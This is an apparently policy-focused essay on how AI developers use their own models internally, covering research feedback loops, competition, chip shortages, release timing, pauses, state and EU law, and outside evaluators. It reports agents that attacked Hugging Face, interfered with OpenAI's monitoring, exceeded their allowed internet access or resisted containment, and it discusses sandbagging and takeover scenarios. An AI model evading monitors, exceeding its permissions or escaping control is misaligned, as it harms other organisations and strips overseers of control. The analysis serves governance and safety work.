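Even a strong loop may not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use ten hours of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. However good the AI gets, the total can't fall below ten hours, so efficiency at most doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call a burst of progress that ends this way a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing programs run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

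Computing power could be another bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, while final training runs took 10%. A million automated researchers with good ideas would still have to wait for chips to test them. Some past algorithmic improvements also worked best in very large models, so better algorithms alone may achieve less if a company's computing power stops growing. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues more broadly that using models internally does not remove such bottlenecks.

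Each trip round the loop also takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions (2026)* shows that growth can head towards infinity within a fixed period only if this generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Suppose each generation of models is twice as capable as the last. If every generation takes three months, capability doubles four times a year, which is extremely fast but never becomes infinite. If the first generation takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into six months. The time needed for training and experiments probably cannot shrink that far.

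Something less extreme, such as a growth spurt, might be enough for a decisive lead if it gave one company a large advantage before the others caught up. If research ran five times as fast for three months, the company would make 15 months of ordinary progress in that time. A rival that started three months behind would then be 15 months of ordinary progress behind, until it had its own spurt.

### From a research lead to control

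A company that leads in AI research also doesn't necessarily lead in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) likewise disputes the inference that AI would surpass people in every field soon after developers automate AI research. An AI that designs excellent training programs may be poor at running a factory or winning an election.

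Narrow abilities could still be dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues expect rapid progress in fields such as software, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed skill with software more than broad knowledge. Progress in a narrow field might also lead to discoveries that help in other fields, such as ways for models to learn new tasks from fewer examples.

Physical power would probably take longer to gain. Cotra considers it plausible that a company with exclusive use of vastly superior AI could quickly develop weapons that threatened the American military. But it would have to obtain materials and build and test the weapons without attracting attention. Outsiders could interrupt that work if they knew about it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* emphasizes the risk that a company could build up power undetected, in which case courts, governments and competitors might not know they had anything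 to resist.

Cotra worries mainly about a company whose AI obeys it, which is a different danger from a misaligned model. An obedient model gives the company's managers the power that comes with its lead, while a misaligned model may let them believe they hold this power as it pursues its own aims. Rivals with weaker models would have trouble resisting in either case, but only a misaligned model also threatens the company that built it.

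For now, the small-share objection largely holds against the argument about a decisive lead. The available estimates do not show that research feedback already sustains itself, and a developer would still have to turn a research lead into power over other organisations. That could change, because a modest increase in the strength of the feedback might make it self-sustaining. Outsiders could be slow to notice. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much developers spend running models for their own research, one of the figures needed to measure the feedback.

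## Whether competition limits internal use indirectly

Competition does not cap how much access a developer gives its own model, but it can change what managers find worthwhile. A company that needs revenue may release a model sooner, and one short of chips may run fewer agents internally. Competition can also increase internal use, because a company that falls behind has more reason to use its best model heavily and keep it from competitors.

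### Pressure to earn revenue

A model that only its developer can use brings in no sales, but the developer still has to pay for chips. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than 20 times what it spent in all of 2023. A company can pay bills that large only from sales or investors' money, and investors expect sales eventually.

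Releases can also bring in data. Raj Gajwani, a former Google executive, argues in The Star's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026) that the company that wins at coding this year gets the raw data it needs to build the best models next year. If he is right, a developer that uses its coding model only internally forgoes income and training data.

OpenAI went on releasing models while insiders debated whether to stop. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use on 17 November, a week before Mills reported the debate. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. This is only their opinion, but it suggests that people inside the companies feel pressure to sell.

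However, a developer can satisfy its customers without releasing its best model. Suppose its best model scores 165 on some test, its current product scores 158, and a rival releases a model that scores 160. The developer can win customers back with a model that scores 161 and keep its best model for its staff. OpenAI's November releases fit this pattern, since Exame describes them as distinct from the unreleased systems under debate. Developers also don't base every release decision on revenue. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to gain time to meet its safety criteria, and Anthropic told Mills that it may hold back even when this is costly.

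More vendors could lengthen the time a developer uses a model internally before releasing it. A developer gains by waiting as long as a month of exclusive use is worth more to it than a month of sales. Suppose exclusive use is worth $1.5 billion a month, and the model would earn $2 billion a month in a market with five equal vendors but only $1 billion in a market with ten. The developer would release the model immediately in the first market and wait in the second. However, with ten vendors, a rival is more likely to release an equally good model soon, which would make exclusive use worth much less. Nobody has published either amount for a real developer, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

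### Customers and researchers need the same chips

A chip running an agent for a researcher cannot process a customer's request at the same time. When chips are scarce, internal use therefore reduces the developer's sales.

AI chips were scarce for much of 2026. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* cites an estimate that the price of renting Nvidia's H100 chips on a one-year contract rose by 60% in a year. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?*, Amodei said in May that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but had seen about 80-fold.

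Scarce computing power restricts internal work. A former Google employee told The Star that engineers who tried to use the company's own coding tools often ran into capacity limits. Shortages can affect even senior researchers. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a pioneer of modern AI. According to Hindustan Times, he later told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing power in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI soon afterwards.

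Neither case shows that the chips went to customers. Shazeer's team lost them to another project, and the engineers may have been competing with colleagues. Anthropic doesn't automatically put customers first either. The estimated share of its computing spending that served them fell while they wanted more than the company could supply.

The shortage is also uneven. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some AI companies may have committed to more servers than they can use, according to people who buy and sell computing power. A developer can sometimes rent a rival's spare chips, as Anthropic did from SpaceX and xAI.

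A shortage of chips limits how much work agents do, but not what they are allowed to do. An agent that can approve changes to training code needs no more computing power than one that can only suggest them. Monitoring also uses chips if a second model has to check each of the first model's actions. A developer short of computing power might therefore run fewer agents, but it might also supervise them less.

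### How long one model stays ahead

Close rivals make it harder for a developer to keep an advantage, so they reduce the chance that research feedback gives one company a decisive lead. Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index to measure how long leads last. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. The median model held the lead for about seven weeks.

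The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but some of those changes were between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1, for example, replaced OpenAI's o1-mini, and the two led for 194 days in total. Judging by Epoch's scores and release dates, OpenAI also led from 10 June to 18 November 2025, and again from 11 December 2025 until at least mid-June 2026. In that last period, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 beat OpenAI's existing models, but that same day OpenAI released a model that scored slightly higher.

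Even so, OpenAI's rivals were close. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, scored 161.0, while the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.3. Each score is uncertain by several points. Epoch counts any increase as a change at the top, but notes that some leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

The count covers only released models, so it cannot show who has the best model internally. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, dates Anthropic's first internal deployment of Claude Mythos to 24 February. On that day, one of OpenAI's models led Epoch's index.

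Epoch's scores allow a rough estimate of how far a developer's internal model could be ahead of its public one. The highest score rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 161.3 in April 2026, or about 1.3 points a month. If internal models improved at the same pace, a developer whose staff got new models three months before its customers would have an internal model about four points better than its product. That is more than ten times the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. A ranking of internal models could therefore differ greatly from the public ranking, but outsiders cannot compile one.

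Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best of them had trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. If a closed developer's staff used models three months ahead of the leading public ones, people who relied on open models would be about seven months behind those staff.

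Close rivalry may also make developers less careful. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warns that trying to keep several companies at the same level conflicts with preventing an AI takeover, because a tighter race leaves less time for safety work.

### Whether developers' staff use rival models

Competition could divide access inside a developer among several companies' models if its staff used them, as many customers do. A misaligned Gemini model would have less opportunity to cause harm at Google if Claude did half of the company's programming, and staff could use each model to check the other's work. Press reports describe some use of rival tools at Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, all of which develop their own models.

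| Company | Rival tools that staff used | Restriction | Who imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Claude Code, in some DeepMind teams | A ban for most staff, with exceptions | Google |
| Meta | Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex | Limits on how engineers use them | Meta |
| Microsoft | Claude Code | Cancellation of most licences by mid-2026 | Microsoft |
| xAI | Claude, through the coding tool Cursor | Loss of access in January 2026 | Anthropic |

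Google's ban is for security reasons, and employees with a business case can request an exception. Three former employees told The Star that some of the DeepMind teams using Claude Code were working on Gemini. If so, Anthropic's model has helped write software for Google's. Google has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so the two are partners as well as competitors.

Meta is trying to rely less on outside tools, partly because they are expensive. The Information's *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex* describes a memo telling some teams to pause tasks in case rivals' output got into Meta's training data. The memo warned of "serious escalations with partner companies". The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex* reports that Meta is also building its own coding assistant, MetaCode.

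Microsoft gave thousands of employees access to Claude Code in December 2025. About six months later, it was cancelling most of those licences and moving developers to its own GitHub Copilot CLI, according to *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026) and other news reports. The official reason was to standardise on one tool, but The Decoder cites sources who said that saving money was a major motive. TechRadar's *Microsoft may discontinue Claude Code internally* reports that Claude models would remain available inside Copilot CLI, so Microsoft could drop a rival's product without replacing the model behind it.

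This record is thin and relies heavily on leaked documents and unnamed former employees. None of the reports gives the share of work that rival models did or the permissions they had. There is little public evidence that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI rely on each other's models. The State of AI, a newsletter, reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025 over benchmarking (comparing models on tests), which is a much smaller role than everyday programming.

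### Contract terms and withdrawn access

Contracts discourage developers from using rival models for some of their most sensitive work. The Decoder reports that the terms of service of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from using a model's output to build competing systems. This rule is unlikely to affect a bank, but an AI developer may break it by training its own model on a rival's answers. Developers are therefore likely to generate training data with their own models, and a misaligned model could influence its successor most directly by generating that data.

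The terms allow some use of rival models in other work. For example, a developer might be allowed to use Claude Code on an ordinary internal application even if it could not train a model on Claude's answers. Meta's rules, which are narrower than a complete ban, prohibit engineers from using AI output for code analysis or to create test tasks, and still require human review.

Suppliers can also cut off a rival. The State of AI reports that in June 2025, when OpenAI was considering buying the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic ended Windsurf's access to Claude with less than five days' notice. Anthropic later cut off xAI too, a decision Storyboard18 links to the company's terms against building competing products. The Pragmatic Engineer calls such bans common among AI developers.

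xAI co-founder Tony Wu told his team that losing access to Claude would hurt productivity but "rly pushes us to develop our own coding product / models", according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding*. Here, competition between vendors encouraged a developer to depend more on its own models.

The restrictions do not always work. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* reports that the training went on for months and continued after Anthropic withdrew xAI's official access. This did not divide access inside xAI, because the model in use would still have been xAI's own.

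Whether a developer's staff can use a rival's model depends partly on the rival's commercial strategy. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI said it would end Cursor's access to its models, while Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

Even where staff freely use several models, the developer can stop dividing work among them whenever it wants, because a single management chooses the tools. Microsoft withdrew most of its Claude Code licences within months. A developer could similarly move work from a rival's model to its own whenever its managers thought their model was good enough.

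### Rivalry as a reason for deeper internal use

Google's response to Anthropic in 2026 is the clearest recent example of competition increasing internal use. According to Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*, DeepMind researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better than Gemini, and Google formed a team to catch up. The company put more emphasis on coding models for internal use, which it has to train on its own private code.

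heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* reports that Google does not intend to release these models, because they contain trade secrets. They could still help it to build better public ones. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, urged employees to use internal agents for multi-step tasks, with the long-term aim of an AI that can improve itself.

Google also pressured staff who were slow to adopt the tools. Android Authority describes mandatory training, tracking of how much employees use the internal coding tool Jetski, and a requirement to use AI for certain tasks. A former employee told The Star that performance reviews take AI use into account.

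Pressure from a rival led Google to train models on private code, keep them internal and push employees to use them. Google might have done some of this without Anthropic's lead in coding, but probably with less urgency. The case is weaker evidence about the permissions models are given, because training a model on private code gives it information about that code, which is different from letting it change live systems.

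A developer in a race also has reasons to review AI-written work more lightly. Having an engineer read every change delays work, and the delay seems worse when a rival is moving faster. The Star describes a clash at Google between AI researchers who want to move as fast as possible and senior engineers with exacting standards for code. The clash shows that the incentive exists and that people inside a company can resist it. None of the reports establishes that Google relaxed its review because of Anthropic.

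Rivalry can also discourage release. Stix and colleagues expected that a company might withhold a model that speeds up AI research, because using it internally could be worth more than selling it. Google's plans partly support this, although its stated reason was to protect trade secrets, not to keep the benefit of faster research for itself. Sottiaux's remark that Astra gave OpenAI a competitive advantage before its general release is closer to their prediction, but OpenAI then released the model.

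The evidence from 2026 shows that competition encouraged OpenAI to keep selling new models but encouraged Google to keep some models internal. A developer's response probably depends on whether it earns more from customers than it gains from a research lead, and that balance could change as models become better at research.

### Releasing models sooner

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that developers should not delay a model's public release unless they also slow its development and internal use. Its main concern is a growing gap between the models developers use and those the public can see.

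In the essay's account, an AI takeover happens after a release, but the released system's aims depend on the internal model that helped build it. A safety test just before release may therefore come too late. By then, the system may be able to appear safe, influence the decision about its release, or escape. Competition would also give the company a strong reason to release such a useful product.

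Earlier release would let more people see what AI can do while there was still time to respond. It would also give outside researchers better models to study, and spread powerful tools among many organisations instead of leaving them with one. The essay argues that release to selected partners misses most of these benefits, and that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos publicly soon after training it. A footnote recommends that developers publicly release models nearly or fully able to automate AI research before using them for their own research.

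The obvious objection is that customers could misuse the models. A developer can watch a few thousand employees much more closely than millions of customers, some of whom may want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The essay considers the risk of catastrophe from models at the level of Mythos quite low, but accepts that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably make the world safer in the short term.

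The paper's conclusions about the following years are less certain. Wider access helps people who defend computer systems as well as those who attack them, and gradual releases give society time to adapt. A long delay followed by a sudden jump in available capabilities can leave defenders unprepared. The balance of benefits and risks also depends on the type of danger. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a developer can more easily train a model to refuse dangerous biological requests without hindering defenders.

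This reply is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. A defender with early access can find a software flaw and release a fix within days, whereas a new vaccine takes much longer. A developer could also give defenders access before everyone else, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The essay acknowledges that keeping the public well behind in this way might be the best protection against misuse, but it would be expensive and require discipline.

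Another objection is that rivals could use a released model to speed up their own AI research or copy its abilities through distillation. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest disadvantage of early release, but offers a guess that the benefits outweigh it. It suggests that safeguards could block customers from using a model for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do.

Those safeguards would weaken the proposal's main benefit. If a developer's staff could use a model for AI research and its customers could not, the two groups would have very different abilities in the field that matters most for building successors, even though both had access to the same model. Terms that bar customers from using the model to create competing systems have a similar effect. A public release closes the gap only if customers can use the model for the same work as the developer's staff.

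Even complete equality of this kind would not reduce the model's permissions inside the company, which managers would still set. Outsiders could study the model sooner and might find a fault that the developer had missed. They would be better able to respond to harm, but would have no say over the permissions that made it possible.

Cotra's proposal in Planned Obsolescence would restrict internal use more directly. She is interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, mainly to prevent one company from gaining unaccountable power. Under such a rule, a developer could not use a model it considered too dangerous to sell. Google would also have to sell its coding models trained on private code or stop using them. An outside body would have to check compliance, since a developer could otherwise keep a better model secret.

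## What can limit internal access if competition does not

A limit on internal access can bind only the model, or it can also bind the managers who decide what the model may do. An agent without a password for the computers that hold the model weights should be unable to access them, but a manager can give it the password at any time. A law against doing so would bind the manager too. Many measures bind neither the model nor its managers, and only require the company to tell outsiders what its models can access. A report may alert people to a dangerous permission, but the agent keeps that permission until someone with authority removes it.

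### Controls inside the company

A developer can divide permissions by role, record and review what agents do, and require approval before staff start using a new model. Role-based permissions apply the principle of least authority, so an agent that reviews code can read it but not change it. Staff can use logs to reconstruct an agent's actions afterwards, and a monitor that checks each action beforehand can block some of them.

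Withholding a permission is generally safer than granting it and watching how the agent uses it. Monitoring helps only if a person or another model recognises misbehaviour in time, and the monitoring itself can fail. According to the lawsuit described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents in internal use had been able to interfere with its monitoring. Sources also told Mills that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, though the article gives no measurements.

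Delaney and colleagues think that safety arguments based on permissions and monitoring are strongest when the developer regularly has people attack those controls. Charnock and colleagues describe one such attack, in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks on part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. His findings are a good reason to test such systems before relying on them.

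Before using Claude Mythos Preview widely inside the company, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment. The review included checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. If the results had been bad, Anthropic could have kept the model away from its systems. But a day of testing reveals little about how a model behaves over weeks of work, and OpenAI discovered some failures of its May 2026 mathematics model only once staff were using it.

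Kwon and Casper list stronger controls that developers could use: networks with no internet connection, special hardware to protect the weights, monitoring for disloyal employees, and checks on suppliers. These cost money and slow work, so a company that fears losing a race has a reason to postpone them.

### Pauses and the pressure to resume

Developers have also cut back internal use after something went wrong. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that it had withdrawn its mathematics model and later returned it to limited use with better safeguards. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent went beyond the internet access it was supposed to have, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Anthropic disclosed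 on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's September pause restricted access most directly, because a model without tools can still answer questions but can't change a file or start a training run. OpenAI announced the restriction within days of the incident, without an order from a court or regulator. A developer can therefore reduce its models' access quickly when its managers want to.

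Managers can restore access just as quickly. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left the decision to OpenAI itself. In a close race, pausing also threatens a company's lead. Since 2024, the median lead among released models has lasted about seven weeks, so halting all progress for two weeks could reduce a leading company's lead by more than a quarter.

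In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models, to take competition into account. Transformer reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The limit therefore doesn't apply when competition is closest, which is also when managers have the strongest reason to grant wide permissions. Anthropic still paused some of its training six months later, so a company may hold back more than its policy requires.

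### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) explicitly covers internal use. It applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on large developers. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also review their safeguards when they decide to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

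The public can read the framework, with some parts removed, but the developer's summaries of its internal-use risk assessments go confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Kwon and Casper describe the summaries as quarterly, but the statute, as Delaney and colleagues quote it, requires them "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule".

Neither the framework nor the summaries need any official's approval. According to Delaney and colleagues, a developer must follow the plan it publishes, but the law sets no minimum standard for the plan. If a company writes that no agent may change live systems without a person's approval, it must follow that rule, but if it writes nothing on the subject, its managers can decide for themselves. They can also rewrite a rule if they publish the change within 30 days.

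The first public dispute over compliance came quickly. In February, Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating the law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI denied the accusation. OpenAI had already released the model, so outsiders could compare it with the company's promises. They would have had much less evidence about a model that the company used only internally.

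SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. Large developers must give employees who handle serious safety risks an anonymous way to report concerns, and must update them monthly on the investigation. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours when people are in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same wording on internal use as California's law. Kwon and Casper note that it gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and requires them to register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. They also note that the act has no equivalent whistleblower protection and covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in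 New York. Like California's law, it leaves the content of the plan to the developer.

### The European Union and a federal bill

The EU's AI Act is less explicit about internal use but may reach further. Its definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use", which Pistillo reads as covering internal deployment. The act's rules for general-purpose models are narrower and apply only to models placed on the market. But according to one of the act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Any developer that connects a model to internal tools probably does this.

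A Code of Practice explains how companies can comply with the rules for general-purpose models. Companies that sign it must assess serious risks throughout a model's life, protect against sabotage by the model, and tell the European AI Office how they have used the model, including any use in developing or testing other models. They must also justify accepting the remaining risks, although each company defines its own criteria for what is acceptable.

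Experts disagree about how much of this applies to a model used only internally. Kwon and Casper write that the AI Office would receive mainly a high-level description of the developer's procedures, because detailed reports on a model are due only when the developer places it on the market. But they also accept the recital's reasoning, under which many internal models would count as placed on the market and so require detailed reports. Delaney and colleagues say only that the framework "arguably" addresses internal use.

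The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. It would also prohibit developers from deploying a system without complying. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the prohibition would not apply to a model used only inside it.

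| Law or bill | What brings internal use under it | Who receives information | What limits the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Use of a frontier model by a large developer, with a safeguards review for "extensive" use | The public sees the framework, and state officials see the risk summaries | Its own published plan |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, for models with a connection to New York | The public and New York officials, in the same way | Its own published plan |
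| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Arguably, putting a system into service for the developer's own use | The European AI Office | For signatories of the code, their own criteria for acceptable risk |
| US federal bill | Developing an advanced system for use in commerce | The Department of Energy, on request | A prohibition on release without compliance |

### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper tested these four frameworks in January 2026 and found gaps in their scope, timing and information.

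The gap in scope comes from undefined terms. California and New York attach a duty to extensive internal use without saying whether "extensive" refers to hours, the number of staff or how much the company depends on the model. A developer could let hundreds of researchers use a model for weeks and call it testing. Kwon and Casper suggest looking at what the system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or lets it access sensitive infrastructure. This approach would suit internal access well, but a regulator would still depend on the company to describe the system honestly.

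Internal models change faster than developers report on them. An agent might gain permission to read the training code in January, to propose changes in February and to make them in March. The developer decides what matters enough to disclose, so it could treat each step as too small to report.

Even an important new model can fit between two reports. Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February to 7 April before the company announced it, which is 42 days. If summaries are due every 90 days and internal use can start on any day, the chance that a due date falls within those 42 days is

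$$\frac{42}{90} \approx 47\% .$$

In most cases, the first summary to cover such a model would therefore arrive after its announcement. A late summary can still be useful, but nobody outside the developer can act on it during the period of internal use.

The information gap is the hardest to close. State officials receive summaries but not the test results behind them, and neither state law provides a way to check whether a summary is accurate. New York's register identifies the developers but not the models they use internally, and a regulator that can demand documents still has to know which ones to ask for.

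Hugging Face detected the July attack itself, so Kwon and Casper's assumption that information must come from inside the developer does not always hold. Outsiders may learn about an internal model when it affects their own computers, but this gives them no warning of sabotage that stays inside the developer.

### Rules that would bind managers

California's response to the attack goes beyond SB 53's reporting duties. At the end of September, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) quotes him saying that developers must prevent cyberattacks "either during model testing and development or once models are placed into service". On this view, a company is responsible for what its models do even before they have customers.

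California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the claims rest on public nuisance law, which covers dangers to the community, and on the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both are much older than any AI legislation, and neither requires a model to be on sale.

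The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Such an order could set a binding limit on internal access, because it could forbid a particular permission or kind of test regardless of what managers thought. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

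A lawsuit is also a slow and uncertain way to limit access. Bonta acted after OpenAI's models had broken into another company. An internal deployment that caused no visible trouble might never come to a prosecutor's attention. Even with a subpoena, the state has struggled to learn the facts. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions.

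In other industries, regulators step in before an accident happens. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit detailed plans to the regulator before they begin trials. An equivalent for AI might require a developer to get permission before giving an agent control of a training cluster. None of the frameworks Kwon and Casper compare includes such a requirement.

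They also mention a cap on how much computing power a developer may use to run a model before complying with the rules. A regulator could check this number more easily than a description of the model's work. But the cap would limit only the amount of work the model does, and a harmful change to the training code might take just a few minutes of computing.

Rules also need penalties. Kwon and Casper's options include fines proportional to revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent an internal system, and a ban on releasing models until the company shows that its internal use complies. The release ban would work through competition for customers, so it would hurt a developer that depends on sales but hardly affect a company that sells nothing.

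California Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered research into a "kill switch" for AI agents that escape control, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A switch that officials could operate would constrain a developer's managers as well as its models, but officials could use it only after someone had noticed the escape.

### What developers could be required to report

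To make reports on internal use more informative, Delaney and colleagues propose that each developer write a safety case whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. If a later change undermines the argument, the developer would send the regulator an update within 14 days. A report every three months would cover small changes that add up over time.

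Their reporting standards would require a developer to present the strongest objections to its own conclusions, explain any evidence it left out and describe its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The developer would report on dangers from disloyal employees in a confidential annex, because a published account of the safeguards could help someone evade them.

However, the 14 days are a third of the time that Mythos Preview spent inside Anthropic before its announcement. A model could start work, and might even do harm, before anyone outside the developer had read the argument for its safety.

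The proposal also covers permissions less fully than capability. It applies to systems that are riskier than anything the developer has released, for example because they are more capable, have fewer safety features or were trained in unusual ways. Adding a single tool is not enough. A model that is already on sale but has far wider permissions inside the company might therefore not need a full report, although Delaney and colleagues' definition of internal use mentions expanded access.

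Charnock and colleagues avoid this problem by covering any model that does privileged work for its developer, whether or not it is on sale. They want developers to report in four categories:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models differ from public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and how much of the company's internal computing they use.
- **Usage:** which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
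- **Safety mitigations:** which safeguards exist, how the developer has tested them, and how the models score on tests for misalignment.
- **Governance:** which uses the company prohibits, who can use the models, and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. A new privileged use would count as a significant change even if the developer thought its existing safety case covered it. For companies that find the full list too burdensome, Charnock and colleagues propose four disclosures: the behaviours the company monitors and its planned responses, the gap in capability between internal and public models, the safeguards, and the share of training changes that people review. The shortlist leaves out prohibited uses, though disclosing them would reveal more about the depth of a model's access than most of the other items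 would.

Delaney and colleagues' proposed safety standard has another weakness. It allows an internal deployment to carry some risk, as long as it does not add meaningfully more risk than publicly available AI systems and other tools already create. This is a sensible way to judge whether an internal model would help someone build a weapon. But if a rival releases a more dangerous model, the baseline rises and the developer may accept more risk internally. The comparison also provides little guidance on whether an internal model might sabotage its successor, since the models ordinary customers use have no access to the developer's training code.

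Both proposals make access more visible without forbidding any of it, but they could still influence managers. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies behave more carefully when they expect others to examine their practices, and that some will want a reputation for being the best. They also think developers have little incentive to mislead, because regulators can use a published framework as a record if a claim turns out to be false. That argument assumes somebody can discover that the claim was false, which they acknowledge is difficult without access to the models and the systems around them.

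### Outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer and can see more than a published report contains. On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give independent evaluators this kind of access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. At the end of the month, executives of six large technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

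Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that evaluators are supposed to have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training and speak with staff. But Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it. Anthropic is also discussing pilot projects with non-profit groups that would use their own money.

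OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error | Narrower than METR proposed, with a second study not yet agreed |
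| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment bears most directly on internal access. One of the claims it will examine is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. OpenAI will provide training data, monitoring records and unreleased models as evidence. If Apollo found such an attempt, readers would learn of something that customer surveys and public tests could not reveal.

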